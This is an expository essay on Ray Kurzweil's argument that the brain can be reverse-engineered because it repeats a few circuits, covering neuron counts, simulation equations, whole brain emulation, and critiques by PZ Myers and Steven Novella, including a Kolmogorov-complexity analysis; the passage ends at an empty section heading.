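# Reverse-engineering the brain from repeated modules: the argument, the simulations and the critics

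## Neurons, repeated circuits and what it means to simulate them

Reverse-engineering the brain means working out how brain tissue produces perception, movement and thought, in enough detail to build a machine that works the same way. Size is an obstacle, since a human brain holds tens of billions of nerve cells. Some writers, most famously the American inventor Ray Kurzweil, argue that the task is easier than this number suggests because large parts of the brain consist of a few small circuits repeated many times. They conclude that a model of one such circuit can be scaled up. This is the modular-redundancy argument, and a module is a circuit that recurs nearly unchanged across a brain region. Critics answer that the repeats differ from one another, and that brains work because of those differences. A third group would avoid the dispute by scanning one particular brain and copying it, differences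 included.

Two regions are central to the dispute. The cerebral cortex is the folded sheet that covers most of the human brain. The cerebellum sits beneath it at the back of the head.

### Neurons, synapses and plasticity

A neuron is a cell that signals electrically. Its branches, the dendrites, collect input from other neurons, and a single thin fibre, the axon, carries its output away. At rest, the inside of the cell sits at a negative voltage relative to the outside, around −70 millivolts (mV) in many neurons. Input pushes the voltage up or down, and the neuron fires a spike only if the voltage rises past a threshold. The spike is a pulse of about a millisecond that travels along the axon at full size. A neuron's spikes all look much alike, so the information lies in which neurons fire, how often and when.

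The axon ends at synapses, the junctions through which one neuron affects another. A spike that reaches a synapse usually releases a chemical that slightly changes the receiving neuron's voltage. Excitatory synapses raise the voltage, which makes a spike more likely, and inhibitory synapses lower it. Scientific American's *The brain, solved* gives the human brain about 100 trillion synapses, which is more than a thousand per neuron. The size of the voltage change is the synapse's strength, and experience alters it. Circuits learn through lasting changes in these strengths, called plasticity. Two circuits with the same wiring diagram can therefore do quite different things, which matters for any claim about repeated circuits.

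### Where the neurons are

The cerebellum has most of the brain's neurons, although the cortex has most of its mass. *The Human Brain in Numbers* (Herculano-Houzel, 2009) reports 16 billion neurons in a cortex of 1,233 grams and 69 billion in a cerebellum of 154 grams, out of about 86 billion in the whole brain. These figures come from breaking the tissue down into a uniform suspension and counting the cells in samples of it.

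The well-known totals are uncertain. Goriely (2024), in *Eighty-six billion and counting*, points out that they rest on four brains, all from men aged 50 to 71, and calculates a 95% confidence interval for the mean of 73 to 99 billion neurons. Lent's group applied the same technique to five brains from women aged 71 to 84 and found 62 to 72 billion. Lent (2025), in *Yes, the human brain has around 86 billion neurons*, nevertheless defends the figure of 86 billion, but recommends caution in using it. For the cortex alone, the review *The uniqueness of the human brain* lists three studies with averages of 10.2, 16.5 and 21 billion. The cerebellum still holds most of the brain's neurons on any of these counts.

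The cortex handles sight, hearing and touch, plans and starts voluntary movement, and supports language and reasoning, with different areas specialising in different jobs. The cerebellum coordinates and times movement. Damage to it does not paralyse people, but they stumble, slur their speech and control their eyes poorly, as Fiez and Stoodley (2024) explain in *Small but Mighty*. They argue that the cerebellum does something similar for language and thought, predicting what comes next to keep performance fast and accurate. One example of its role in movement is the optokinetic response, a reflex in which the cerebellum sends a command that turns the eyes to follow a slowly drifting visual scene, reducing blur.

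### The circuits said to repeat

The cerebellar cortex, the outer sheet of the cerebellum, has three layers and only a handful of neuron types. Signals enter along mossy fibres, many of which come from the pons, a relay in the brainstem. Mossy fibres excite granule cells, tiny input cells that make up nearly all of the cerebellum's neurons. Each granule cell sends its axon up towards the surface, where the axon splits and runs straight in both directions as a parallel fibre, crossing the dendrites of many Purkinje cells. Purkinje cells are large neurons, each with a wide, flat fan of dendrites, and they carry the output of the cerebellar cortex. They fire steadily and inhibit the neurons of the deep nuclei, clusters in the core of the cerebellum that send its signals to the rest of the brain. The deep nuclei neurons fire faster when the Purkinje cells slow down.

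Other cells regulate this path. Parallel fibres excite Golgi cells, which inhibit the granule cells, so the granule layer damps its own activity. Parallel fibres also excite stellate and basket cells, which inhibit the Purkinje cells.

The remaining input is the climbing fibre, which comes from the inferior olive, another brainstem structure, and winds around a Purkinje cell's dendrites. In the eye reflex, mossy fibres carry signals about the motion of the scene, while climbing fibres signal how far the image still slips across the retina, which is the error that remains after the eyes have moved. On the classic theory, this error signal changes the strength of the parallel-fibre synapses that were active at the time, so that the next response is more accurate. Engineers call learning from such a signal supervised learning, and Fiez and Stoodley regard it as the cerebellum's distinguishing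 role.

Yamaura, Igarashi and Yamazaki (2020), in *Simulation of a Human-Scale Cerebellar Network Model on the K Computer*, modelled the human cerebellum with 819,200 granule cells, 4,096 stellate cells and 1,024 each of Golgi, basket and Purkinje cells in every square millimetre, and a single cell representing the inferior olive. That makes 800 granule cells for each Purkinje cell. These numbers suit a computer's grid but don't match the anatomy closely, since the measurements the modellers cite give 330 to 650 Purkinje cells per square millimetre. Granule cells do, however, outnumber Purkinje cells by hundreds to one in the brain. Yamaura and colleagues compare the regularity of the tissue to a crystal's, and this regularity helps explain why the cerebellum became the favourite example of a brain region with a module.

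The cerebral cortex is a harder case. Most of it has six layers, numbered from the surface down. In the textbook scheme, layer 4 receives much of the input from the thalamus, the relay through which sight, hearing and touch reach the cortex. Layers 2 and 3 link cortical areas with one another, layer 5 sends signals to lower parts of the brain and the spinal cord, and layer 6 sends signals back to the thalamus. Layer 1 consists mostly of fibres. The main output neuron is the pyramidal cell, which excites its targets, whereas the Purkinje cell suppresses its own.

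Many connections run up and down through the layers, and neurons stacked above one another tend to respond to similar things, such as touch on the same patch of skin or edges at the same tilt. This pattern led to the idea of the cortical column, a vertical cylinder of cortex, often drawn about half a millimetre wide, whose neurons share some response properties. Many authors propose the column as the cortex's module, but some prefer a much thinner unit, the minicolumn. *Human Brain/Cloud Interface*, a speculative paper on linking brains to computers, describes the minicolumn as a chain of pyramidal neurons surrounded by inhibition. Neuroscientists still disagree about how similar columns are to one another.

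### How a computer simulates a neuron

The simplest practical approach treats the whole cell as a single voltage and ignores its branches. A model neuron of this kind is a point neuron, and the standard version is the leaky integrate-and-fire model:

τ · dV/dt = −(V − V_rest) + R · I

Here V is the neuron's voltage, V_rest its resting voltage, I the input current and R the resistance of the cell membrane. The product R · I is the voltage by which a steady input would eventually raise V. The time constant τ sets how slowly V responds. The first term on the right is the leak, which pulls V back towards rest, and the second is the effect of the input. Under a separate rule, when V reaches the threshold, the program records a spike, returns V to a reset value and holds it there for a short refractory period.

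A digital computer advances V in small steps of length Δt:

V(next) = V + (Δt / τ) · [−(V − V_rest) + R · I]

Yamaura and colleagues give their Purkinje cells a time constant of 10 milliseconds (ms), resting and reset values of −70 mV and a threshold of −50 mV, and advance the model in steps of 0.1 ms. Suppose V is −60 mV and the input supplies an R · I of 25 mV, a figure invented for the example. The leak term is −(−60 + 70) = −10 mV, and adding the input gives 15 mV. Since Δt / τ is 0.01, V rises by 0.15 mV, to −59.85 mV. This is below the threshold, so the cell does not spike and the program moves to the next step. If the input holds steady, V reaches −50 mV after 110 steps, or 11 ms. The cell then resets and, with a refractory period of 1 ms, fires about 58 times a second. With an R · I below 20 mV it would never fire, because the leak would cancel the input before V reached the threshold.

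A network model repeats this update for every neuron, 10,000 times for each second of brain activity. If the computer runs slower than real time, the slowdown factor is the number of seconds it takes to simulate one second of brain activity. In the cerebellar model, all eight cell types use the same equation and differ in a few parameters. The inferior olive cell, for instance, has a refractory period of 1,500 ms, compared with 1 ms for every other type, so it fires less than once a second.

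The input current comes mainly from the synapses. Each arriving spike produces a current whose size depends on the synapse's strength. This current fades over about 2 ms at the fastest receptors and about 100 ms at the slowest. The strengths stay fixed unless the programmer adds a rule for changing them, so a model can produce lifelike spikes without being able to learn.

Point neurons also have no shape. A multi-compartment neuron restores it by dividing the branches into short pieces, each with its own voltage, and letting current flow between neighbours. For piece k of an unforked branch:

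C · dV_k/dt = I_k + g · (V_k−1 − V_k) + g · (V_k+1 − V_k)

C is the piece's capacity to store charge, I_k is the current that enters through its membrane and synapses, and g measures how easily current passes along the branch. The membrane current can include the current through individual ion channels, the pores whose opening and closing generate real spikes. The equations then produce spikes without a separate rule.

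The location of a synapse now matters. An input far out on a branch has a weaker effect at the cell body than an equal input close to it, and inputs that arrive together on one branch can combine in ways that scattered inputs cannot. This added realism requires more computation. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues) estimates that simulating one mouse neuron takes between 0.3 and 4 million arithmetic operations a second, across models that range from a point neuron to a neuron of five compartments. Each extra compartment also adds parameters that modellers have to measure or guess.

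### Simulation and emulation

Neither kind of model neuron settles what a model of the brain has to reproduce. Sandberg and Bostrom (2008), in *Whole Brain Emulation*, draw the distinction that later authors have adopted: a simulation matches a system's outward results, while an emulation matches them by reproducing the internal causes, at some stated level of detail. They also give it a formal version. Let the original have an internal state x, which changes by a rule f and yields an output by a rule g:

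x(next) = f(input, x) and output = g(x)

A model with rules F and G simulates the original if it produces the same outputs from the same inputs, within a tolerance. It is an emulation if F is also the same as the original's rule f, apart from a one-to-one relabelling of the states.

The word "emulation" comes from computing. An emulator lets a new computer run an old one's programs by reproducing the old machine's processor, memory, input and output. It leaves out the electronics, since the programs depend only on the stored bits and what the processor does with them. A brain emulation would need a similar cut-off, a scale below which further detail doesn't affect what the larger parts do. Sandberg and Bostrom assume that one exists, and accept that emulation would be infeasible if it did not. They list eleven candidate levels, from abstract information processing down to quantum interactions,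 and place networks of integrate-and-fire neurons on the fourth and compartment models on the fifth. In set phrases such as "cerebellum simulation", "simulation" is used more loosely to mean any computer model of a brain region.

### Three projects under one name

Reverse-engineering the brain can mean any of three projects. One is to learn how the brain's circuits solve problems and use the same principles in machines, which may look nothing like brain tissue. Artificial neural networks, which borrow simplified neurons and learning rules, are an example. This work depends on knowing why a circuit is effective, and it succeeds if the machine does its job.

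Another project is to scale up a standard circuit. Yamaura and colleagues filled a tile of one square millimetre with neurons, then added tiles until the model reached human size. A granule cell in the model has a 5% chance of connecting to any given Purkinje cell within a strip 1 mm long and 0.1 mm wide. Because the wiring was not traced from an actual cerebellum, it is at best right on average and does not reproduce that of any individual animal. The natural test is whether the model's activity resembles that of typical tissue.

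The remaining project is to copy one particular brain. This requires a connectome, which is a map of that brain's neurons and the synapses between them, and the local rules for how each part changes from moment to moment. Sandberg and Bostrom argue that a team could in principle run the copy with little understanding of the whole, and without knowing why a given piece of cortex is organised as it is, although they concede that some theory is needed to recognise which data matter. They also distinguish two levels of success. A species-generic emulation shows the full range of human behaviour and capacity to learn, while an individual emulation retains most of the memories and skills of the person scanned.

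The modular-redundancy argument helps some of these projects more than others. If the cortex repeats one circuit, an engineer looking for principles needs to understand only that circuit, which a modeller could also build and repeat to make a full-sized cortex. Someone copying a particular brain gains much less, because what that brain has learned lies in the differences between the repeats.

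## Kurzweil's argument that repetition makes the brain simple enough to copy

Ray Kurzweil developed systems for recognising print and speech before he became known for his forecasts, and since 1999 he has predicted that a computer will pass for a human in conversation by 2029. The modular-redundancy argument is part of his case that engineers can build such a computer by studying the brain. He set it out in *The Singularity Is Near* (2005) and returned to it in talks, in an August 2010 reply to the biologist PZ Myers, in *How to Create a Mind* (2012), and in *The Singularity is Nearer* (2024). None of these presents the argument as a list, but together they support the following version.

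1. The brain's innate design comes from the genome, which holds little information: about 50 million bytes after compression, roughly half of them for the brain.
2. So small a design can produce so large an organ because it describes a few small circuits and has them repeated many times. One module fills the cerebellum and another fills the cortex.
3. The repeats differ from one another through random variation and through learning. An engineer can produce the variation with random numbers and the learning by training the machine, and so has no need to copy either.
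4. Models of several brain regions already behave like the originals in tests, and a modeller can enlarge such a model by adding more of the same circuit.
5. Computing power and the resolution of brain scanners grow exponentially, so the missing data and a machine large enough for the full model will arrive within decades.

Therefore, engineers can work out the brain's few circuits, repeat them at full size in a computer and train the result to human level.

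The argument depends mostly on the claim that the repeated modules differ only through chance and learning. If evolution also built in differences that the brain needs, a machine made of identical modules would lack them, no matter how accurate the modules were or how fast the computer ran.

### How much design the genome can hold

DNA is a text in four letters, so each of its base pairs carries two bits. Kurzweil's calculation, in its 2010 form, runs as follows:

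3 billion base pairs × 2 bits = 6 billion bits

6 billion bits ÷ 8 = 750 million bytes (he says about 800 million)

800 million bytes, compressed about 16 times = 50 million bytes

50 million bytes ÷ 2 = 25 million bytes for the brain

25 million bytes ÷ 25 bytes a line = 1 million lines of computer code

A reader quoted the steps up to the 50 million bytes in a Slashdot discussion thread from the same month, *Ray Kurzweil Does Not Understand the Brain* (2010). The figure of 25 bytes a line follows from Kurzweil's last two figures.

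The compression is the least secure step in the argument. Lossless compression shortens a text without discarding anything, for instance by storing a repeated passage once and noting where it recurs. Shrinking the genome sixteenfold this way would require about 94% of the text to be redundant. Kurzweil (2007) cites Alu, a sequence that he says recurs 300,000 times. An Alu sequence is about 300 letters long, so 300,000 copies would total about 90 million letters, or 3% of the genome. He adds that many other sequences repeat in the same way, but the copies are seldom identical, and a lossless method has to record every difference. His estimates of the genome's size have also changed, from 12 million bytes in 2002 to 30 to 100 million in 2006 and 50 to 100 million in 2007.

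The argument doesn't depend on compressing the genome. Storing one byte for each of the brain's 100 trillion synapses would take 125,000 times as much space as the uncompressed genome. In the 2007 talk Kurzweil estimated that a full description of a mature brain would need thousands of trillions of bytes, and concluded that the design is a billion times simpler. His figures give a ratio closer to 100 million (5,000 trillion bytes divided by 50 million bytes), which is still enormous.

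Kurzweil compares the genome with the formula for the Mandelbrot set, z → z² + c, to explain how a short description can yield something as intricate as the brain. For each point c on a plane, z starts at 0 and the formula is applied repeatedly. If c is −1, z alternates between −1 and 0 for ever, so the point belongs to the set. If c is 1, z keeps growing (1, 2, 5, 26 and so on), so the point lies outside. The formula is a few characters long, but a map of the set has detail at every magnification, and a sharp image of it can fill billions of bytes. Kurzweil calls the genome's version of this a probabilistic fractal, because chance also affects how each repetition turns out.

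The comparison concerns the length of a description, not the difficulty of finding the formula from the picture alone, which is the problem facing anyone who studies a finished brain. Kurzweil accepts that nobody can learn how the brain works by reading the genome. In his 2010 reply, he argued that the genome limits how complicated the brain's innate design can be, and said that the way to reverse-engineer the brain is to examine the brain itself. Myers objected that a genome does not describe a brain at all, because the brain takes shape through a long process of development.

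A small genome does not imply a single repeated circuit. Kurzweil said in 2007 that the design of the cerebellum takes up only tens of thousands of bytes. At that rate, 25 million bytes could hold hundreds of different designs that size. He can reply with his 2005 claim that most of the genome's information about the brain describes the internal structure of each type of neuron, and little of it describes wiring. But then the case for repetition has to come from anatomy.

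### What the design leaves to learning

A mature brain contains far more information than the genome could have supplied, and Kurzweil attributes the rest to experience. In his account, the connections within a newborn's brain regions are largely random, within limits set by the genome. Experience then strengthens the useful connections, and many of the others disappear. He said in 2007 that the cerebellum fills up with meaningful information as a child learns to walk, talk and catch a ball. An engineer therefore has to reproduce only the system that can learn, which is much smaller than everything an adult has learned.

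This makes the task smaller, but the resulting machine would begin roughly where an infant does. Kurzweil said in 2010 that even a perfect simulation of the cortex would do nothing until someone trained it. He treats copying a particular adult as a different and much larger job. In 2005 he estimated that a machine would need 10¹⁶ calculations a second and 10¹³ bits of memory to perform the brain's functions, but as much as 10¹⁹ calculations a second and 10¹⁸ bits to hold an individual person's mind. That is up to a thousand times the speed and 100,000 times the memory, which gives some idea of how much he thinks a standard circuit leaves out.

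### One module for the cerebellum and another for the cortex

Kurzweil's main example of repetition is the cerebellum. He paraphrased the genome's instructions for building it as wiring four types of neuron together in a certain way, repeating this ten billion times, and varying each repeat at random within fixed limits (Kurzweil, 2006). The four types match the anatomy fairly well if stellate and basket cells, which are similar, count as one type.

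A uniform structure with many jobs needs some explanation. Kurzweil's, in 2005, was that different parts of the cerebellum receive different inputs and learn different synaptic strengths, while the computation stays the same. He described that computation in terms of basis functions, which are simple functions that add up to a complicated one:

output = w₁ · b₁(input) + w₂ · b₂(input) + w₃ · b₃(input) + …

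Each b is a fixed, simple response to the input, and each w is a weight that learning can change. With enough basis functions, the same arrangement can approximate many relations between sensory input and suitable muscle commands. To catch a ball, the brain then only has to learn weights that turn the ball's apparent motion into suitable leg and arm movements, without solving the equations of its flight. On this view, two patches of cerebellum with identical wiring can do unrelated work.

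Kurzweil took longer to claim that the cortex repeats a single module. In 2005 he called it the least understood part of the brain, and wrote that the brain has several hundred regions with specific functions and patterns of connection. By 2010 he described the cortex as one basic module, considerably more complex than the cerebellum's, repeated about a billion times. In *How to Create a Mind* and the interviews around it, he lowered the number of repeats to 300 million. "Neocortex is neocortex," he told O'Keefe (2013), in *Can we reverse-engineer the brain?*, meaning that the six-layered part of the cortex runs the same algorithm everywhere. He put the module at roughly 100 neurons, and acknowledged that many neuroscientists assume different regions run different algorithms.

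The idea of a uniform cortex predates Kurzweil's argument. In 1978 the neuroscientist Vernon Mountcastle proposed that the whole neocortex repeats a single mechanism, with the cortical column as its unit. Hundreds of Kurzweil's modules would fit inside one column.

### Checking the counts against measured neuron numbers

Kurzweil's module counts can't all be right. Dividing the measured number of neurons in each region by his number of modules gives the average size a module could have.

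| Region and date of the claim | Modules claimed | Measured neurons | Neurons available per module |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cerebellum, 2006 to 2010 | 10 billion | 69 billion | about 7 |
| Cortex, 2010 | 1 billion | 16 billion | 16 |
| Cortex, 2012 and 2013 | 300 million | 16 billion | about 53 |

Seven neurons are too few for the cerebellar module he describes. Granule cells outnumber Purkinje cells by hundreds to one, so the cerebellum has fewer than 700 million Purkinje cells, and at least nine modules in ten would lack one and therefore have no output of their own. Seven neurons also could not regularly include all four types, because nearly all of the cerebellum's neurons are granule cells. If the module is instead a Purkinje cell together with the cells that serve it, the number of repeats drops to hundreds of millions at most, each with hundreds of neurons or more.

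In the cortex, 300 million modules of 100 neurons each would contain 30 billion neurons, nearly twice the usual count of 16 billion and well above the highest published average, 21 billion. A summary of the book, Forte Labs' *a pattern recognition theory of mind*, suggests where the total came from. It gives 500,000 cortical columns of about 60,000 neurons each, or 30 billion neurons, which divide into exactly 300 million groups of 100. If the figure was derived this way, it depends on an assumed module size rather than a count of modules in tissue. Starting from 16 billion neurons would give 160 million modules.

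Kurzweil could correct these errors and keep his conclusion, because a circuit repeated 100 million times still has a much shorter description than one with no repetition. But the errors show that his modules are not units that anatomists have identified and counted. The clearest example is the 2010 figure, which leaves 16 neurons for a module that is supposed to do the basic work of thought.

### The cortical module as a pattern recogniser

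*How to Create a Mind* also proposes that each cortical module learns to recognise one pattern. In this account, which Kurzweil calls the pattern recognition theory of mind, the modules form a hierarchy, and the patterns at one level are parts of the patterns at the next.

When someone reads a word, for example, low-level modules respond to strokes such as uprights, slants and curves. Their outputs go to modules for individual letters, which in turn send outputs to modules for whole words. Signals also travel downwards. If a smudge hides the last letter of "plum", the first three letters partly activate the module for the word, and its downward signal makes the module for "m" readier to respond to a faint trace. Higher levels would handle phrases, then ideas. Modules at every level have the same structure and differ only in the patterns they recognise. According to a note on the book at Fourmilab,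 the genome seems to direct the wiring inside each module, and training then adjusts the strengths of its connections.

Such a brain would be convenient for an engineer because a single program could serve at every level. In *How to Make a Mind*, an article drawn from the book, Kurzweil (2013) describes how he would build one. He would begin with networks already trained to recognise speech, printed characters and the structures of language. The system would then read documents repeatedly, learning about one more level of concepts each time, because a hierarchy can learn only one or two levels at once. Once one digital cortex had learned something, all the others could copy it. He would also add parts that the biological brain lacks, including a module that searches the system's ideas for contradictions.

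This theory goes well beyond the anatomical claim, because two patches of cortex could have similar wiring without either of them recognising patterns in Kurzweil's sense. The psychologist Gary Marcus found little new in the theory except its name. He pointed to a 1980 model of vision that was similar in spirit and to more recent work by the inventor Jeff Hawkins. He added that programmers had tried many systems of this general kind, often with poor results.

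### Regional models and the step to full size

Kurzweil's evidence that researchers can capture brain circuits in software comes mainly from two models. One is a University of Texas simulation of the cerebellum, with about 10,000 neurons, which learned a simple reflex much as animals and people do. In his 2007 talk he conceded that it had far fewer neurons than a real cerebellum, but said that it "can easily be scaled up". The human cerebellum has about 69 billion neurons, nearly seven million times as many. Adding neurons is easy if every patch is the same, so Kurzweil was assuming the uniformity that his argument has to establish. The simulation also doesn't show what the remaining neurons in a human cerebellum do, since 10,000 were enough to learn the reflex.

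His other main example is a model of hearing by Lloyd Watts and colleagues. It follows sound through stages, starting with the cochlea, the organ of the inner ear that separates sound into frequencies. Later stages locate the source of a sound by comparing when it reaches each ear and how loud it is there. According to Kurzweil, the model performs much like human listeners on hearing tests and can pick out one speaker against background noise. Watts used it to prepare sound for speech-recognition software.

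Watts's model is good evidence that careful study of a brain region can lead to useful software, but it has little to do with repetition. Watts reproduced what each stage does to the signal without simulating its neurons, and because the stages do different things, he had to work out each one separately. Kurzweil says in his talks that the model covers regions of the auditory cortex, but the stages he describes in detail in his 2005 book all lie below the cortex. The model therefore can't show that the cortex has a repeated module. If anything, it suggests that reverse-engineering the brain takes a separate investigation for each kind of circuit.

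### Copying principles and leaving out detail

The auditory model does fit Kurzweil's broader aim of extracting principles from the brain. In 2007 he recounted a conversation with Tomaso Poggio, a vision researcher at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology who had doubted that programmers could learn much from the brain. Kurzweil said Poggio now reported a leap in performance after using findings about the early stages of the visual cortex. In Kurzweil's view, such discoveries add to the techniques available for artificial intelligence, even without a complete model of the brain.

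Kurzweil argues that repetition lets a model of the brain leave out most biological detail. In 2005 he wrote that a computer engineer needs physics to model one transistor, but only a few formulas to describe a circuit that multiplies two numbers, although the circuit contains hundreds of transistors. He expects a brain region, likewise, to be simpler to describe than one of its neurons, so a model need not include every dimple on a dendrite. He made an exception for regions that store skills in individual neurons and connections, such as the cerebellum, where he accepted that simulations use detailed models of cells. In 2012 he judged that the Blue Brain Project, Henry Markram's attempt to simulate the brain in biological detail, would be too slow if it modelled every molecule, and that human-level intelligence would need a model of the brain's algorithms.

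The transistor comparison is weaker than it looks. Engineers design transistors so that their small irregularities don't affect the result of a multiplication, and they know in advance what the circuit is for. Evolution didn't have to separate the brain's physical details from its computation in this way. A detail of a dendrite may be noise or part of the computation, and researchers have to find out which before leaving it out of a model.

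### Exponential growth

Kurzweil's timetable comes from the remaining premise, his law of accelerating returns, which holds that information technologies improve exponentially because each generation helps engineers design the next. His record on computing is good. In *The Singularity is Nearer*, he reports that a dollar buys about 11,200 times as much computing power as it did in 2005, after inflation. That is between 13 and 14 doublings in about 18 years, or one every 16 months, which matches the rate he gives elsewhere in the book.

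By Kurzweil's own figures, computing power is no longer the obstacle. He says a virtual machine that Google offered for rent in 2023 could perform about 2.6 × 10¹⁹ operations a second, which is 2,600 times the 10¹⁶ he allowed in 2005 for a machine that performs the brain's functions. The two kinds of operation are not strictly comparable, and his allowance may have been low. If every neuron in a human brain needed as much computing as the State of Brain Emulation Report estimates for a mouse neuron, the total would be 3 to 34 times higher than he allowed. The margin is large enough to cover both uncertainties. But nobody has a model of the brain that would do something intelligent if it ran on such a machine.

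Scanning was supposed to supply the data for that model. In 2005 Kurzweil wrote that the resolution of noninvasive scanners, measured by volume, was doubling every year. After eighteen years at that rate, the smallest visible block of tissue would be 64 times narrower, so a scanner that resolved one millimetre in 2005 would by now resolve about 16 micrometres, the width of a cell body. Functional scans of living people still resolve only blocks some hundreds of micrometres across, each holding thousands of neurons. Even a perfect scanner would supply only measurements, which researchers would still have to turn into an account of how a circuit works. Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen objected that this kind of understanding does not grow exponentially.

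### What changed by 2024

Kurzweil's view of artificial neural networks changed more than his view of the brain. In *How to Create a Mind* he doubted their potential and preferred hidden Markov models, which he had used successfully in speech recognition. These are statistical models that infer a hidden sequence, such as words, from a noisy one, such as sounds. By 2024 neural networks with many layers had produced the most impressive results in artificial intelligence, and the new book gives them the most prominence. It still has a section on the cerebellum's modular structure, but now uses it to help explain why networks of simple units succeed. It also describes deep learning as already re-creating the powers of the neocortex.

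This retelling supports Kurzweil's long-standing view of the brain, that many simple, similar units can acquire complicated abilities through training, but it weakens his 2005 claim that understanding the brain's circuits was the best route to intelligent machines. He attributes the breakthrough to additional layers, more training data and cheaper computing, and recalls that the first such networks came before anyone knew in detail how biological ones are organised. He also writes that one of their key advantages is that they can solve problems their builders do not understand.

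## The critics' case and the dispute over the genome

In August 2010 Kurzweil spoke at the Singularity Summit, and a press report repeated his calculation that a million lines of code might be enough to simulate the human brain. PZ Myers, a biologist at the University of Minnesota, Morris, replied in a furious blog post, *Ray Kurzweil Does Not Understand the Brain*, which the technology site Gizmodo reprinted.

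Myers's main objection was that the genome does not contain the brain's design. In his account, it contains molecular tools, along with regulatory switches that make cells respond to their surroundings. A brain forms only as billions of cells divide, move and signal to one another, and biologists understand a small fraction of those signals. He compared the genome to data and development to the program that uses it. Getting a brain from the genome would therefore require simulating the whole of development.

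Myers gave two proteins as examples. RHEB is a chain of 184 amino acids, which he reckoned Kurzweil's method would shrink to about 12 bytes of code. Its effect on cell growth depends on how it interacts with several other proteins, and researchers learned this by disturbing one protein and measuring what happened to the others. They worked out the role of FABP7, a protein of 132 amino acids, in the same way. Myers also complained that biologists could not yet predict how a protein folds from its sequence. That complaint is now dated. In 2020, DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 predicted the shapes of many proteins with near-experimental accuracy, though knowing a protein's shape still doesn't tell a biologist everything it does in a living cell.

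Kurzweil replied that he had meant the genome only as a limit on the complexity of the brain's innate design, and that he had allowed two decades for the work, not the one decade given in the press report. His reply answers the protein examples, which would be decisive only against a plan to compute a brain from its DNA. It doesn't settle whether the genome's size limits anything an engineer cares about.

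### Myers's rejoinder and Novella's assessment

In *Kurzweil still doesn't understand the brain*, Myers answered that measuring a seed does not limit the complexity of what grows from it, because each later interaction adds information. He compared Kurzweil to someone who counts the transistors in an Intel processor and announces that operating systems and computer games must be simple. A perfect imitation of the processor would not include the game *Halo: Reach*.

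The comparison weakens Kurzweil's argument less than it seems to. A game is added to a processor after manufacture, so it corresponds to what a person learns, which Kurzweil already attributes to training.

Myers's other argument was that the cortex's repeated elements differ in ways that matter and that the genome does not specify. He accepted that the cortex is a layered structure in which similar elements recur in broad arrays, but added that each pyramidal neuron is also "as unique as a snowflake". A generic brain made of identical pyramidal neurons would not work, and a copy of Kurzweil's own brain made that way would be even further from the original.

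This is a fair objection to identical copies, which Kurzweil never proposed. Differences that the genome does not specify must come from chance or the environment, and his plan uses random numbers for chance and training for the environment. Myers needed to show that some differences are essential and that neither method would reproduce them, but he only asserted that they matter.

The neurologist Steven Novella assessed both sides in *Kurzweil vs Myer on Brain Complexity* (2010). He agreed with Kurzweil that modelling brain regions was a productive line of research, and he thought Myers was too harsh. On the genome, he agreed more with Myers. Kurzweil had written that the genome limits the information in the brain "prior to the brain's interaction with its environment", and Novella answered that no brain exists without that interaction. The visual cortex needs light to organise itself, depth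 perception needs both eyes, the motor system needs to work against gravity, and the language areas need exposure to language. Some of the brain's basic organisation therefore comes from outside the genome.

Novella also agreed that modules recur in enormous numbers, but denied that a description of one module plus an instruction to repeat it could describe the brain. Each copy has its own meaningful pattern of connections to other regions and to the body. He allowed that repetition might come close to describing the primary visual cortex, where neurons form a grid that corresponds to the visual field. But he said nobody knew how a pattern of connections in the areas that handle words and plans represents a word, or even how hard it would be to find out.

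### What a short description guarantees

Kolmogorov complexity helps to separate the good part of Kurzweil's argument from the bad. The Kolmogorov complexity of an object x, also called its description length and written K(x), is the length of the shortest program that prints x and stops. A string of a million zeros has a tiny K, because a short program can print "0" a million times. Most strings of a million random digits can't be printed by a program much shorter than the string itself.

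A very small example shows what a short description does and does not tell an engineer. Stephen Wolfram, a physicist and software developer, studied a family of rules that fill in a grid of 0s and 1s one row at a time. In the rule he numbered 30, each new cell depends on three cells in the row above:

new cell = left XOR (centre OR right)

"OR" gives 1 if at least one of its inputs is 1, and "XOR" gives 1 if exactly one of them is. Start with a single 1 in a row of 0s. The first five rows are as follows:

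| Row | Cells |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0 0 0 0 1 0 0 0 0 |
| 1 | 0 0 0 1 1 1 0 0 0 |
| 2 | 0 0 1 1 0 0 1 0 0 |
| 3 | 0 1 1 0 1 1 1 1 0 |
| 4 | 1 1 0 0 1 0 0 0 1 |

The middle cell of row 2, for instance, has three 1s above it. "1 OR 1" is 1, and "1 XOR 1" is 0, so the cell is 0. Further down, the left edge stays fairly regular, but the middle column (1, 1, 0, 1, 1 and so on) looks so irregular that Wolfram used it to generate random numbers.

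Three cells can take eight combinations of values, so eight bits specify the rule. After a million rows the growing triangle contains a trillion cells, but its description length is at most the eight bits for the rule, about 20 bits for the number of rows, and a short program that applies the rule. As with Kurzweil's Mandelbrot set, a small design produces an intricate object. The interactions between its parts don't lengthen the description, so Myers was mistaken, in this technical sense, to say that each interaction adds information.

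A short rule can still be hard to find. There are only 256 rules of this kind, so a computer could try them all. If each new cell depended on seven cells above it, the rule would still fit in 16 bytes, but there would be about 3 × 10³⁸ rules to try. The number of possible designs that fit in Kurzweil's 25 million bytes for the brain has about 60 million digits. Engineers would not search blindly, since they can examine brains, but the shortness of the design does not help them recognise it.

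Nobody has found a formula that gives the middle cell of a distant row directly, so a computer running the rule has to calculate the rows in between. The picture also depends on the starting row. If that row consists of a thousand coin flips instead of a single 1, the same rule produces a different picture, and the description usually grows by about a thousand bits.

The same accounting applies to a brain:

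K(brain) ≤ K(genome) + K(environment) + K(chance events) + c

The last term, c, is the length of whatever interprets the genome. A cell interprets it through chemistry, but a computer would need a program that simulates that chemistry. The program need not be very long, since the laws of physics are brief and the genome itself encodes most of the cell's machinery. But it would have to follow the reactions in billions of developing cells, which would be far too slow to be practical. A program that produced a brain's abilities without simulating the chemistry would run faster, but nobody knows how long it would be. The genome therefore sets no firm limit on how much code an engineer would have to write, which was estimated at a million lines.

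The environment term matters less than Novella suggested. Every normal childhood supplies light, gravity and speech, and a modeller could provide these with cameras, a simulated body and recordings. But his examples do rule out copying the circuit first and considering its input later, because some of the circuit forms only in response to that input.

*Lost in translation* draws a different conclusion from the same mismatch. It compares the genome's 6 billion bits with about 10¹⁴ bits for the brain's synapses, and infers that much of the brain's functional architecture cannot be the same in everyone. This follows only if short rules do not generate the architecture. For example, eight bits specify the rule for Wolfram's triangle, and everyone who ran it for a trillion cells would get the same pattern.

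### The genomic bottleneck

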